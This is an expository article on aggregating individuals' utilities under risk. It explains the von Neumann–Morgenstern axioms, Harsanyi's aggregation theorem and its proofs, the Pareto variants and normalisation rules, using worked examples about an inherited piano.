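# Combining people's utilities when fairness conflicts with the axioms of expected utility

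## Lotteries, utilities and unanimous preference

Preference aggregation means turning several people's preferences into one ranking that a group, or anyone acting for it, can use to make choices. Economists and philosophers have studied it most closely for choices whose results depend on chance, because expected utility theory defines exactly what consistent preferences are in such cases. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if each person's preferences and the group's all satisfy that theory, and the group follows unanimous preferences, then the group must rank its options by a weighted sum of the people's utilities. These premises leave little room for some ordinary ideas about fairness, such as the idea that tossing a coin can be better than picking a winner outright, even though the premises look mild.

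An aunt dies and leaves one piano. Her niece Alice and her nephew Bob both want it, about equally as far as anyone can tell, and neither has the better claim. The executor of the will can give it to Alice, give it to Bob, or toss a coin. Tossing a coin seems the decent thing to do, even though it can only lead to one of the two results she could have chosen outright. Whether the executor can consistently judge the toss better than both of those results depends on what consistency requires of preferences over chances.

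### Lotteries and the four axioms

An outcome describes how things turn out in every respect that anyone concerned cares about. A is the outcome in which Alice has the piano, and B is the outcome in which Bob has it. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to one, so the coin toss is the lottery ½A + ½B. A sure thing counts as a lottery with all its probability on one outcome. We assume that everyone accepts the same probabilities, because disagreement about them raises a separate problem.

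Lotteries can also be prizes in other lotteries. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example with three outcomes and two lotteries, p = (0.7, 0.3, 0) and q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Suppose a device delivers p with probability 0.6 and q otherwise. The chance of the first outcome is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the full mixture 0.6p + 0.4q is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Expected utility theory treats the two-stage gamble and this single lottery as the same. This is a substantive assumption, because a person might care about how a chance came about as well as how large it is.

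Here p ≽ q means "p is at least as good as q", p ≻ q means "p is strictly better than q" and p ~ q means "p and q are equally good". John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory in the 1940s, put four conditions, the VNM axioms, on such a ranking.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two lotteries are comparable. | p ≽ q or q ≽ p |
| Transitivity | Rankings chain together. | If p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r |
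| Continuity | No lottery is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it overturns every strict preference. | If p ≻ q ≻ r, then αp + (1−α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1−β)r for some α and β strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred. | p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r, for every r and every α with 0 < α ≤ 1 |

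All four axioms have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether anyone must be able to compare making two more people literate with letting two more people reach the age of sixty, as completeness requires. Transitivity is easier to defend. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will trade from one to the next, pay a little for one of the trades, and end up with what she started with but less money. Continuity can seem absurd if it means risking death for ten dollars, but people take that risk when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

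Independence is the axiom people most famously break. In a case from the economist Maurice Allais, someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. The first option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the remaining 66. Many people take the sure $2,400. If the prize on those 66 tickets is changed to nothing under both options, many people choose the second option instead. By independence, the change should make no difference, because in each choice the 66 tickets pay the same under both options. Allais's case concerns a gambler's fear of ending up with nothing when a sure gain was available, whereas the executor's doubt about independence, if she has one, comes from fairness.

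### What the utility numbers fix

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms to arithmetic. With finitely many outcomes, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there are numbers u(x), one for each outcome x, such that

p ≽ q if and only if EU(p) ≥ EU(q), where EU(p) = Σ p(x)u(x).

EU(p), the expected utility of p, is each outcome's VNM utility for the person times its probability, added up over all outcomes. Li wrote out the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

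The proof also shows how to find the numbers. Suppose the executor has a third option, S, which is to sell the piano and split the money. Alice likes A best and B least, so A gets 1 and B gets 0 on her scale. She then chooses between S for certain and a gamble that yields A with some probability and B otherwise. She will be indifferent at exactly one probability, and that probability is her utility for S. Say it is 0.6. Bob ranks B first and A last, and he is indifferent between S and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of B and A otherwise, so his utility for S is 0.7. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, build a whole utility scale in this way from gambles between bananas and coconuts.

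The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary. If we multiply Alice's numbers by 10 and add 5, her utilities for B, S and A go from 0, 0.6 and 1 to 5, 11 and 15. The ranking of every lottery stays the same, and so do the ratios of differences between utilities. S is still six tenths of the way from her worst outcome to her best, since (11 − 5)/(15 − 5) = 0.6. In general, if u represents a person's preferences through expected values, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

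This freedom makes no difference to one person's own choices, but it matters a great deal when two people's utilities are added together. Here are the totals for the piano on three pairs of scales, each of which represents Alice's and Bob's preferences equally well.

| Scales | Alice gets it (A) | Bob gets it (B) | Sale (S) | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | Sale |
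| Alice 0 to 10, Bob 0 to 1 | 10 | 1 | 6.7 | Alice |
| Alice 0 to 1, Bob 0 to 10 | 1 | 10 | 7.6 | Bob |

Any of the three options can rank first, even though everyone's preferences are the same in every row. Even two people with identical preferences over every lottery could differ in how much is at stake for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two travellers who rank the same holidays in the same way, though one would be delighted with the top-ranked holiday and the other considers it only the least bad.

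One could set everyone's scale to run from 0 to 1, but the result would depend on which outcomes the scales cover. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, discuss a case about five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If each child's scale covers only x and y, then x scores 4 and y scores 1, so x wins. If the scales also cover other conceivable outcomes, including ones in which one of the first four children dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing on those children's scales, while the fifth child's life still counts for nearly a full unit, so y wins. Peitler and Schlag derive each way of setting the range from its own list of axioms. Both lists go beyond the VNM axioms, and choosing between them is a further decision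 about how to treat people.

Alice's 0.6 came from her attitude to gambles. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato point out that cubing a person's expected utilities leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged and loses only the convenient averaging formula. So the axioms alone do not justify reading 0.6 as a measure of how strongly Alice feels about the sale.

### No lottery beats all its outcomes

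One consequence of the theorem bears directly on the executor. Take any lottery p, and let M be the highest utility among the outcomes that p might yield. Then

EU(p) = Σ p(x)u(x) ≤ Σ p(x)M = M,

so the outcome with utility M is at least as good as p. An expected-utility maximiser therefore never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its outcomes. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, and it equals that number only when every possible outcome is equally good.

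The same result follows from independence without any utilities. Suppose the executor ranks A at least as high as B. By independence, mixing each of them half and half with A preserves the ranking, so ½A + ½A ≽ ½B + ½A. The left-hand side is just A and the right-hand side is the coin toss, so A is at least as good as the toss. If she thinks A and B equally good, the same step shows that the toss is exactly as good as either. An executor who ranks the toss strictly above both results therefore violates independence, at least if A and B describe everything that matters about how the toss can end. The fairness objection to the axiom starts from this conflict.

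### Unanimity, before and after the toss

So far, nothing has connected the executor's ranking of lotteries to what Alice and Bob want. Her ranking is the social ordering, written ≽, and person i's preferences are written ≽ᵢ. The two are usually linked by a Pareto condition, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, which requires the social ordering to match people's preferences wherever they all agree. The condition has several versions, some stronger than others.

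- Pareto indifference: if p ~ᵢ q for every person i, then p ~ q.
- Weak Pareto: if p ≻ᵢ q for every person i, then p ≻ q.
- Strong Pareto: if p ≽ᵢ q for every person i, then p ≽ q; and if in addition p ≻ᵢ q for at least one person, then p ≻ q.

Strong Pareto implies both of the others. Applying its first half in both directions gives Pareto indifference. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, also uses that first half alone, calling it semistrong Pareto.

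Weak and strong Pareto differ when some people prefer one outcome and everyone else is indifferent. Let N be the outcome in which the piano rots in storage, and suppose Bob cares only about whether he has it himself. Alice prefers A to N and Bob is indifferent. Strong Pareto therefore ranks A above N, but weak Pareto does not rank them because the preference for A is not unanimous.

These conditions apply to lotteries, so they concern what each person can expect before chance is resolved. Economists call this viewpoint ex ante. The ex post viewpoint is based on final outcomes. A coin toss for the piano treats Alice and Bob alike ex ante, but ex post one of them has a piano and the other has nothing. Ex ante Pareto is the principle that if everyone prefers one lottery to another, society does too. This is weak Pareto for lotteries, though Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use "ex ante Pareto" for the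 strong version. A purely ex post Pareto condition would apply only to comparisons between sure outcomes.

Ex ante conditions are stronger than they may seem. Suppose two people each have an even chance of getting a fruit they like, and otherwise get a coconut, which neither of them likes. In one arrangement, they win or lose together. In the other, exactly one of them wins. If each person cares only about their own fruit, each has the same prospects in both arrangements, so Pareto indifference implies that the arrangements are equally good. Someone who judges ex post may disagree, because only the first arrangement leaves the two people in the same position. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an equivalence of this kind as a step in their proof of Harsanyi's result.

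In another respect, the Pareto conditions are very weak. Peitler and Schlag note that the conditions do not produce a complete ranking by themselves. Alice prefers A and Bob prefers B, so unanimity does not rank A against B. It also does not rank any two different lotteries between A and B, because raising Alice's chance of the piano lowers Bob's.

### The Pareto frontier

From here on, we can plot Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical, with both scaled from 0 to 1 for convenience.

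```
Bob
1.0 | B
    |   .
    |     .
0.7 |       .     S
    |         .
0.5 |           F
    |             .
    |               .
    |                 .
    |                   .
0.0 | N                   A
    +-----------------------
      0        0.5        1   Alice
```

Giving the piano to Alice is the point A = (1, 0), and giving it to Bob is B = (0, 1). A lottery that gives it to Alice with probability t, and otherwise to Bob, has expected utilities (t, 1 − t), so as t goes from 0 to 1 the lotteries trace the dotted line from B to A. The fair coin toss, F, is the midpoint (½, ½). The line is straight because the expected utility of a mixture of lotteries is the same mixture of their expected utilities.

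The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible points at which nobody can gain without someone else losing. If selling the piano is impossible, the frontier is the whole line from B to A, and storage, at N, lies well inside it. If the sale is possible, the frontier includes S, at (0.6, 0.7). S lies above the line, and Alice and Bob both prefer it to the coin toss, at F. The frontier then runs in straight segments from B to S and from S to A, and F is no longer on it. Whether a coin toss is efficient therefore depends on what else is possible.

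Frontiers of this kind never bend inwards, because lotteries between any two feasible points make every point on the line between them feasible. They are therefore closely connected with weighted sums, which multiply each person's utility by a weight before adding. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard facts. Every point on such a frontier maximises some weighted sum with no negative weights, and any point that maximises a sum with all weights positive is on the frontier. In the piano case, the sale has the highest weighted total when Alice's weight is more than 0.5 times and less than 1.75 times Bob's.

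When one person's weight is zero, a wasteful choice can still have the highest possible weighted total. Suppose the aunt also left some records that only Bob wants, and the executor gives the piano to Alice and throws the records away. With a weight of 1 on Alice and 0 on Bob, that choice has the highest possible total, even though Bob could have had the records without making Alice worse off. Che and colleagues describe such points as only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for everyone, but some alternative is better for one person and worse for nobody.

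The straight parts of a frontier cause a different difficulty. Without the sale and the records, the frontier is again the line from B to A. With equal weights, every point on that line has a total of 1, so the coin toss ties with giving the piano to Alice. Slightly more weight on Alice makes A the only best choice, and slightly more on Bob makes B the only best choice, so no pair of weights makes the coin toss the only best choice.

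## Harsanyi's theorem and its proof

The executor could use a weighted sum to choose between the sale, the coin toss and the rest. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that she must do so if she accepts that her own ranking should satisfy the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference. Pareto indifference means that whenever Alice and Bob are both indifferent between two lotteries, so is she.

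In general terms, suppose there are n people whose preferences over lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms, with utility functions u₁, …, uₙ. Suppose the social ordering satisfies the axioms too, with utility function v. Then Pareto indifference holds if and only if there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that

v(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b for every outcome x.

Mathematicians call a sum of this kind, with a constant added, an affine combination. The constant b adds the same amount to the value of every outcome, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The numbers a₁, …, aₙ are the weights, and at this stage some may be zero or negative.

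One direction of the theorem is easy. If v has this form, then society's expected utility for a lottery is the same weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus b. So two lotteries that give every person the same expected utility also give society the same expected utility. The converse is surprising, because Pareto indifference only requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries when every person is, and it is hard to see at first why that should force v to have this form.

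### Alice, Bob and three outcomes

In the piano example, suppose the executor can also sell the piano. She likes selling it best and giving it to Alice least, perhaps because Alice's flat is damp. She is indifferent between giving it to Bob and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of selling it and a 60 per cent chance of giving it to Alice.

| | Alice gets it (A) | Bob gets it (B) | Sale (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
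| Alice's utility | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bob's utility | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Executor's utility | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

If the executor's utility is an affine combination of the other two, these equations must have a solution:

a₁ + b = 0
a₂ + b = 0.4
0.6a₁ + 0.7a₂ + b = 1

They do, with a₁ = 2.4, a₂ = 2.8 and b = −2.4. Even if the executor has never thought about weights, she ranks lotteries exactly as if she multiplied Alice's utility by 2.4 and Bob's by 2.8 and added the results.

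With three equations and three unknowns, we could have solved for the weights whatever numbers the executor had chosen. Pareto indifference placed no constraint on those numbers, because no two different lotteries over A, B and S leave both Alice and Bob indifferent. Even an executor who cannot bear to sell the piano, and who rates A and B at 1 and S at 0, has weights of −10/3 for Alice and −10/3 for Bob. This executor prefers the coin toss to the sale, although Alice and Bob both prefer the sale.

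Pareto indifference starts to matter when we add storage, N, as a fourth outcome, with utility 0 for both Alice and Bob. Compare these two lotteries:

- the sale with probability 10/13, and storage otherwise;
- Alice with probability 6/13, and Bob otherwise.

Alice's expected utility is 6/13 from either lottery, and Bob's is 7/13 from either. The executor must therefore be indifferent too, so 10v(S) + 3v(N) = 6v(A) + 7v(B). For the executor in the table, this gives v(N) = −2.4, which matches the weighted sum for storage. Her ranking of lotteries over A, B and S therefore determines her utility for N. Peitler and Schlag prove the whole theorem in a similar way. They choose a set of outcomes on which some weighted sum always matches society's utility, then use pairs of lotteries like these to determine society's utility for each remaining outcome.

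### A proof for any number of people

The converse has many proofs. The one below uses the lotteries from Hosoya's *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), but replaces that paper's induction on the number of people with a shorter argument similar to fitting a regression line.

Suppose there are m outcomes, x₁, …, xₘ. Choose the weights and the constant so that the affine combination comes as close to v as possible. To be precise, let the residual at outcome xⱼ be

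rⱼ = v(xⱼ) − [a₁u₁(xⱼ) + … + aₙuₙ(xⱼ) + b],

and choose a₁, …, aₙ and b to make the sum of squared residuals, Σrⱼ², as small as possible. We want to show that every residual is zero.

**Step 1.** At the best fit, Σrⱼ = 0, and Σrⱼuᵢ(xⱼ) = 0 for every person i. Let k = Σrⱼuᵢ(xⱼ) and suppose k is not zero. Adding t to the weight aᵢ changes the sum of squares by −2tk + t²Σuᵢ(xⱼ)². This change is negative if t has the same sign as k and is small enough, so the fit was not the best. The same argument applied to b shows that Σrⱼ = 0.

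**Step 2.** Let lottery p give each outcome xⱼ the probability 1/m + λrⱼ, and let lottery q give it 1/m − λrⱼ, where λ is positive and small enough that no probability is negative. Each lottery's probabilities add up to one because the residuals add up to zero. Person i's expected utilities for p and q differ by 2λΣrⱼuᵢ(xⱼ), which is zero by Step 1, so everyone is indifferent between p and q. By Pareto indifference, society is indifferent too, and therefore Σrⱼv(xⱼ) = 0.

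**Step 3.** Replace v(xⱼ) in that last equation by the fitted value plus the residual. By Step 1, all the terms that involve the fitted value vanish:

0 = Σrⱼv(xⱼ) = Σrⱼ² + Σᵢ aᵢ[Σⱼ rⱼuᵢ(xⱼ)] + bΣrⱼ = Σrⱼ².

A sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so the fit is perfect and v is an affine combination of people's utilities.

Any part of v that did not come from people's utilities would create a preference between two lotteries that every person values equally. When there are infinitely many outcomes, Hosoya first finds a finite set of outcomes that determines the weights, leaving out anyone whose utility is already an affine combination of other people's. Adding any other outcome to this set gives another finite problem. The weights cannot change, so the formula also holds at the new outcome.

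According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's own proof tacitly assumed that different people's outcomes can be freely recombined. They report that the philosopher Michael Resnik noticed this in 1983 and that Harsanyi stated the assumption openly only in 1992. The assumption fails in the piano example, because Alice and Bob cannot both have the piano. But the theorem holds without it, a result that *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) credits to Domotor (1979) and Border (1981). The proof above does not use the assumption either.

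Where free recombination is possible, though, it allows a proof that makes it much clearer why utilities are added. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk start from the two people, here Ann and Bob, who each have an even chance of a fruit they like and otherwise get a coconut. Let society's utility be 0 when both get coconuts, x when both get the fruit they like, y when only Ann does and z when only Bob does. By Pareto indifference, a lottery in which they win or lose together is as good as one in which exactly one of them wins, so ½x + ½·0 = ½y + ½z. Hence x = y + z. In the case that defines y, Bob gets a coconut whatever happens to Ann, so y depends only on Ann's utility and rises in proportion to it. The same goes for z and Bob. The sum therefore comes from treating the two lotteries as equally good, which someone who judges ex post may reject.

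### What each version of Pareto adds

Pareto indifference does not determine the signs of the weights, as the example of the executor who could not bear to sell shows. Stronger conditions restrict the signs.

| Condition, in addition to the VNM axioms | What it guarantees about the weights |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Some weights exist, possibly negative |
| Semistrong Pareto | There are weights with none negative |
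| Strong Pareto | There are weights that are all positive |

Semistrong Pareto requires society to find p at least as good as q whenever everyone does. To adapt the regression proof to this condition, we choose the best fit among combinations whose weights are all zero or more. Raising a weight cannot improve that fit, so Σrⱼuᵢ(xⱼ) ≤ 0 for every person. If a person's weight is positive, lowering it slightly cannot improve the fit either, so the sum is zero. The calculation in Step 3 still gives Σrⱼv(xⱼ) = Σrⱼ². If any residual were not zero, society would strictly prefer p to q even though every person found q at least as good. Semistrong Pareto forbids this, so the fit is perfect.

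We can use A, B and S to show that strong Pareto makes both weights positive. Bob is indifferent between the sale and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of B and a 30 per cent chance of A, which is how we found his utility of 0.7. Alice prefers the sale, which gives her a utility of 0.6 rather than 0.3. Strong Pareto therefore requires the executor to prefer the sale too. The executor's expected utility is higher for the sale by 0.3a₁, so Alice's weight, a₁, must be positive. Similarly, Alice is indifferent between the sale and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of B, while Bob prefers the sale. The executor must again prefer the sale, and its expected utility is now higher by 0.3a₂, so Bob's weight, a₂, must also be positive.

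An executor who adopts Alice's utility as her own, with a weight of 1 on Alice and 0 on Bob, also violates strong Pareto on this last gamble, because she is indifferent where it requires her to side with Bob. But she satisfies weak Pareto, since Alice strictly prefers anything that everyone strictly prefers. Weak Pareto therefore allows a dictatorship, which is also a weighted sum.

Pairs of lotteries that matter to only one person also determine whether the weights are unique. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, which condenses several results that the economist John Weymark collected in 1991, Pivato calls the existence of such a pair for every person "independent prospects". Each pair isolates one weight, as the two gambles above did, so only one set of weights is possible once we have chosen scales for everyone's utilities and for v. If we leave the scale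 of v open, we can still multiply all the weights by the same positive number. Hosoya states the same condition in terms of linear algebra, as the requirement that nobody's utility is an affine combination of other people's.

When the condition fails, strong Pareto guarantees only that some set of positive weights represents the social ordering. Other sets that represent it equally well may contain negative numbers. Suppose Alice has a twin with exactly her preferences and the same utility scale. Weights of 1 and 1 on the twins then give the same social ordering as weights of 3 and −1, because only their total matters. Mandler (2005), in *Harsanyi's utilitarianism via linear programming*, derives the results for the different Pareto principles from small variations on one optimisation problem.

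### Starting from weak Pareto

Few people have strong feelings about what society should do when everyone is exactly indifferent. It seems much worse for society to reject something that everyone prefers. Alex Mennen rebuilt the theorem on that more compelling premise in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Mennen had in mind an AI that acts for a whole population, but the argument applies to any social ordering. It has three assumptions:

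1. Every person's preferences and the social ordering satisfy the VNM axioms.
2. If everyone prefers one choice to another, so does society.
3. There is at least one pair of choices, c and d, such that everyone prefers c to d.

Mennen derives Pareto indifference from these. Suppose everyone is indifferent between p and q. Mix a small chance ε of c into p, and the same small chance of d into q. Everyone now prefers the first mixture, (1−ε)p + εc, to the second, (1−ε)q + εd, so society does too. Writing V for society's expected utility, this means that

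(1−ε)[V(p) − V(q)] + ε[V(c) − V(d)] > 0

for every ε between 0 and 1, however small. As ε shrinks towards zero, the second term disappears, so V(p) cannot be less than V(q). Mixing c into q and d into p instead shows that V(q) cannot be less than V(p). So society is indifferent, and Harsanyi's theorem does the rest.

For example, suppose society preferred q to p by 0.01 and c to d by 1. With ε = 0.001, the left-hand side would be −0.00999 + 0.001 = −0.00899, which is negative. A preference that no individual shares would then lead society to reject a mixture that everyone prefers.

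The mixing argument also works if everyone finds p at least as good as q, so Mennen's assumptions imply semistrong Pareto, and some set of non-negative weights must exist. In the comments, Mennen more cautiously derived non-negative weights only for people whose utilities are linearly independent. That extra condition is needed to show that the weights are unique.

The theorem fails without the third assumption. Suppose the executor can give the piano to Alice, to Bob on Monday, or to Bob on Tuesday, and neither Alice nor Bob cares about the day. Alice and Bob want opposite things, so they never strictly agree about any two lotteries, and weak Pareto places no restriction on the executor. She may value only a Tuesday delivery. No weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities can represent her ranking, because every such sum gives the two days the same value. Mennen expects total opposition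 to be very rare in practice, since even bitter enemies usually care about something besides thwarting each other.

"Choice" in the second assumption has to include lotteries. One commenter read it as covering only sure outcomes and proposed a social utility T for three people and four outcomes.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second person | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
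| Third person | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The only strict preference that all three people share among the sure outcomes is for Z over W, and T also ranks Z above W. Mennen replied with a lottery that gives an even chance of X or Y. Its expected utilities for the three people are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so they all prefer it to W, which gives each of them 0. T assigns 0 to both the lottery and W, so T violates the assumption.

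The commenter had also thought that T was not a weighted sum, and later withdrew this. T is the first person's utility plus the second's minus the third's, so its problem is the negative weight. The piano example gives a cleaner counterexample. Suppose an executor rates A and B at 1, the sale at 0.5 and storage at 0. Among these sure outcomes, Alice and Bob strictly agree only that the sale is better than storage, and the executor agrees. Yet her utility is not a weighted sum of theirs, because given her ratings of A, B and storage, she would then have to rate the sale at 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. Her mistake becomes clear once lotteries count as choices, because she prefers the coin toss to the sale, while Alice and Bob both prefer the sale.

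The commenter then added a fourth person whose utility is T, so that T satisfies all three of Mennen's assumptions. Mennen agreed, and pointed out that this is the dictatorship case again, with a weight of 1 on the new person and 0 on everyone else. The example shows that a social ordering can be a weighted sum of people's utilities without being a good one.

### When unanimity nearly holds

An exact theorem can be fragile. If society overrides a unanimous preference now and then, but only when little is at stake, could its ranking look nothing like a weighted sum? Nascimento proved that it could not. Suppose that whenever everyone finds p at least as good as q,

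V(p) ≥ V(q) − ε.

So society may go against a unanimous judgement, but never by more than ε on its own utility scale. Nascimento showed that this condition holds exactly when there are non-negative weights and a constant b such that

|v(x) − a₁u₁(x) − … − aₙuₙ(x) − b| ≤ ε/2 for every outcome x.

A matching result holds for Pareto indifference, with weights of any sign.

One direction is easy and explains the half. If v is always within ε/2 of such a weighted sum, then moving from q to p cannot lower the sum, and the errors at the two ends can lower V by at most ε/2 each, for a total of at most ε. Nascimento proves the harder direction with a minimax theorem. With finitely many outcomes, the distance from v to the nearest such sum is exactly half the size of society's worst violation.

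In the delivery example, suppose the executor rates giving the piano to Alice at 0, a Monday delivery to Bob at 0.9 and a Tuesday delivery at 1. Her worst violation is 0.1, the gap between two days that nobody else distinguishes. A weight of 0.95 on Bob and 0 on Alice gives the three outcomes 0, 0.95 and 0.95, all within 0.05 of her ratings. But if she rates Monday at 0, her worst violation is 1, the whole range of her utility. The theorem then guarantees only that v is within 0.5 of some weighted sum, which is of little use because a constant 0.5 with no weight on anyone is that close too. Nascimento uses an example of the same form, which goes back to Weymark.

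Loosening strong Pareto by ε is not enough to guarantee strictly positive weights, so Nascimento adds a condition on sequences of lotteries. The results relax only the Pareto conditions and still require society's preferences to satisfy the VNM axioms exactly, so the bound does not cover an executor who ranks the coin toss slightly above both of its outcomes.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had another argument for adding utilities, the impartial observer theorem, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace to his first publication in 1953. It concerns an observer who must rank social outcomes while having an equal chance of being any of the n people, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The observer satisfies the VNM axioms and, if certain to be a particular person, would rank everything as that person does. To the observer, each outcome x is then a lottery with an equal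 chance of being each person in x. Its expected utility is (1/n)[w₁(x) + … + wₙ(x)], where wᵢ(x) is the observer's utility for being person i in outcome x. If the better outcome is the one this observer would prefer, society must rank outcomes by the average of people's utilities. The argument needs no separate Pareto premise, and the equal weights come from the equal chances. But the observer has to compare being Alice with the piano to being Bob with the piano, and the aggregation theorem doesn't require such comparisons.

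## What the theorem takes for granted

### Are VNM utilities amounts of well-being?

Harsanyi took his theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that nothing in the VNM axioms makes a person's utilities measure how well that person's life goes. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes Sen's view that Harsanyi had established "only linearity". John Weymark doubted that even the linearity means much, because cubing everyone's expected utilities changes no one's preferences, but the same social ordering is then no longer given by a weighted sum of the results.

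The objection can change what the executor does. Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a well-being equal to the square of their VNM utility, with every scale running from 0 to 1. The sale then gives Alice a well-being of 0.36 and Bob 0.49.

| | Alice gets it (A) | Bob gets it (B) | Sale (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total VNM utility | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Total well-being | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |

An executor who adds VNM utilities with equal weights sells the piano, while a utilitarian who adds well-being gives it to one of the heirs. The two totals differ because VNM utilities include Alice and Bob's dislike of risking their well-being.

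The philosopher John Broome replied in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that Sen's objection assumes we already know what an amount of well-being is. Broome argued that we give such amounts meaning by weighing gains against losses. We already use a person's utilities to weigh her gain if a coin lands heads against her loss if it lands tails, and Harsanyi's theorem shows that we can use the same utilities to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Broome concluded that we have good reason to measure a person's good by these utilities. This won't persuade anyone who thinks we can tell directly that a second piano would benefit Alice less than the first did.

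In their reply, Fleurbaey and Mongin grant Sen an independent measure of well-being. They imagine an observer who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being, and they assume that this observer can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference. In the piano case, no such extension exists. As we saw, there is a mixture of the sale and storage that Alice and Bob both find exactly as good as a certain mixture of A and B, so Pareto indifference requires the observer to be indifferent between the two mixtures. But the observer ranks A and B equally, and above both the sale and storage, so any VNM extension must prefer the mixture of A and B.

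They prove that, in general, the extension exists only if each person's well-being is itself one of that person's VNM utility functions. Let z₁ and z₂ be Alice's and Bob's well-being, and let g be the observer's VNM utility as a function of the total. By Harsanyi's theorem,

g(z₁ + z₂) = g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂),

where g₁ and g₂ are Alice's and Bob's VNM utilities times their weights, with any constant absorbed. Now raise Alice's well-being by d. The right-hand side grows by g₁(z₁ + d) − g₁(z₁), which doesn't depend on Bob. The left-hand side must therefore grow by the same amount whatever Bob's level is, and so whatever total we start from. That makes g a straight line, and g₁ and g₂ are then straight lines too. The argument needs people's well-being to vary continuously and independently over some range.

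So anyone who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must maximise a weighted sum of well-being. The weights may still be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin concede is a weakness from a utilitarian's point of view. A critic can also reject the added assumption, but then maximising expected total well-being can go against everyone's preferences. Someone who maximises it prefers the coin toss, with a total of 1, to the sale, with 0.85, although Alice and Bob both prefer the sale.

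Hosoya thinks society may have good reason to depart from people's own attitudes to risk. If a lottery affects only Alice's money, Pareto indifference makes society exactly as averse to risk as she is. But people who act for others might reasonably be more careful, and there is some evidence that they are. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, notes that in many health settings people take fewer risks when they decide for somebody else.

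### Where the weights come from

The executor's weights of 2.4 and 2.8 came from a ranking she already had. The theorem doesn't help someone who still has to construct a ranking, because every pair of positive weights satisfies the VNM axioms and strong Pareto. The usual remedy is to normalise the utilities, putting everyone's on a common scale, and then add them with equal weights, but different rules for normalising can pick different options.

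Suppose the aunt also left money for one holiday that Alice and Bob must take together. Alice cares almost entirely about the opera. Bob likes the lake and the beach equally and has no interest in the other two.

| | Opera | Lake | Beach | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob's utility | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total with equal ranges | 1 | **1.1** | 1 | 0 |
| Total with equal variances | **2.38** | 2.24 | 2.00 | 0 |

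Range scaling uses the 0-to-1 scales in the first two rows, and the lake wins. Variance scaling divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average. Alice's standard deviation across the four options is 0.42 and Bob's is 0.5, so this multiplies her utilities by 2.38 and his by 2, and the opera wins. Alice's utilities get more weight because three of the four lie close together, which makes her standard deviation small for her range.

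Under both rules, the result can depend on options that nobody would choose. If the city drops out, the standard deviations become 0.45 and 0.47, and the lake then beats the opera by 2.34 to 2.22 under variance scaling. The range totals stay the same. Range scaling is affected if the city stays and the options also include a mountain trek. Alice rates the trek 0, and Bob thinks it is as far below the opera as the opera is below the lake. The opera then rises to 0.5 on Bob's new range and beats the lake by 1.5 to 1.1 under range scaling.

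Peitler and Schlag give a principled reason to treat the city and the trek differently. They call an option comparable if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the remaining options, and the lottery can differ from person to person. The city is comparable because Alice likes it as much as the beach and Bob likes it as much as the opera. The trek isn't, because Bob likes it less than every other option.

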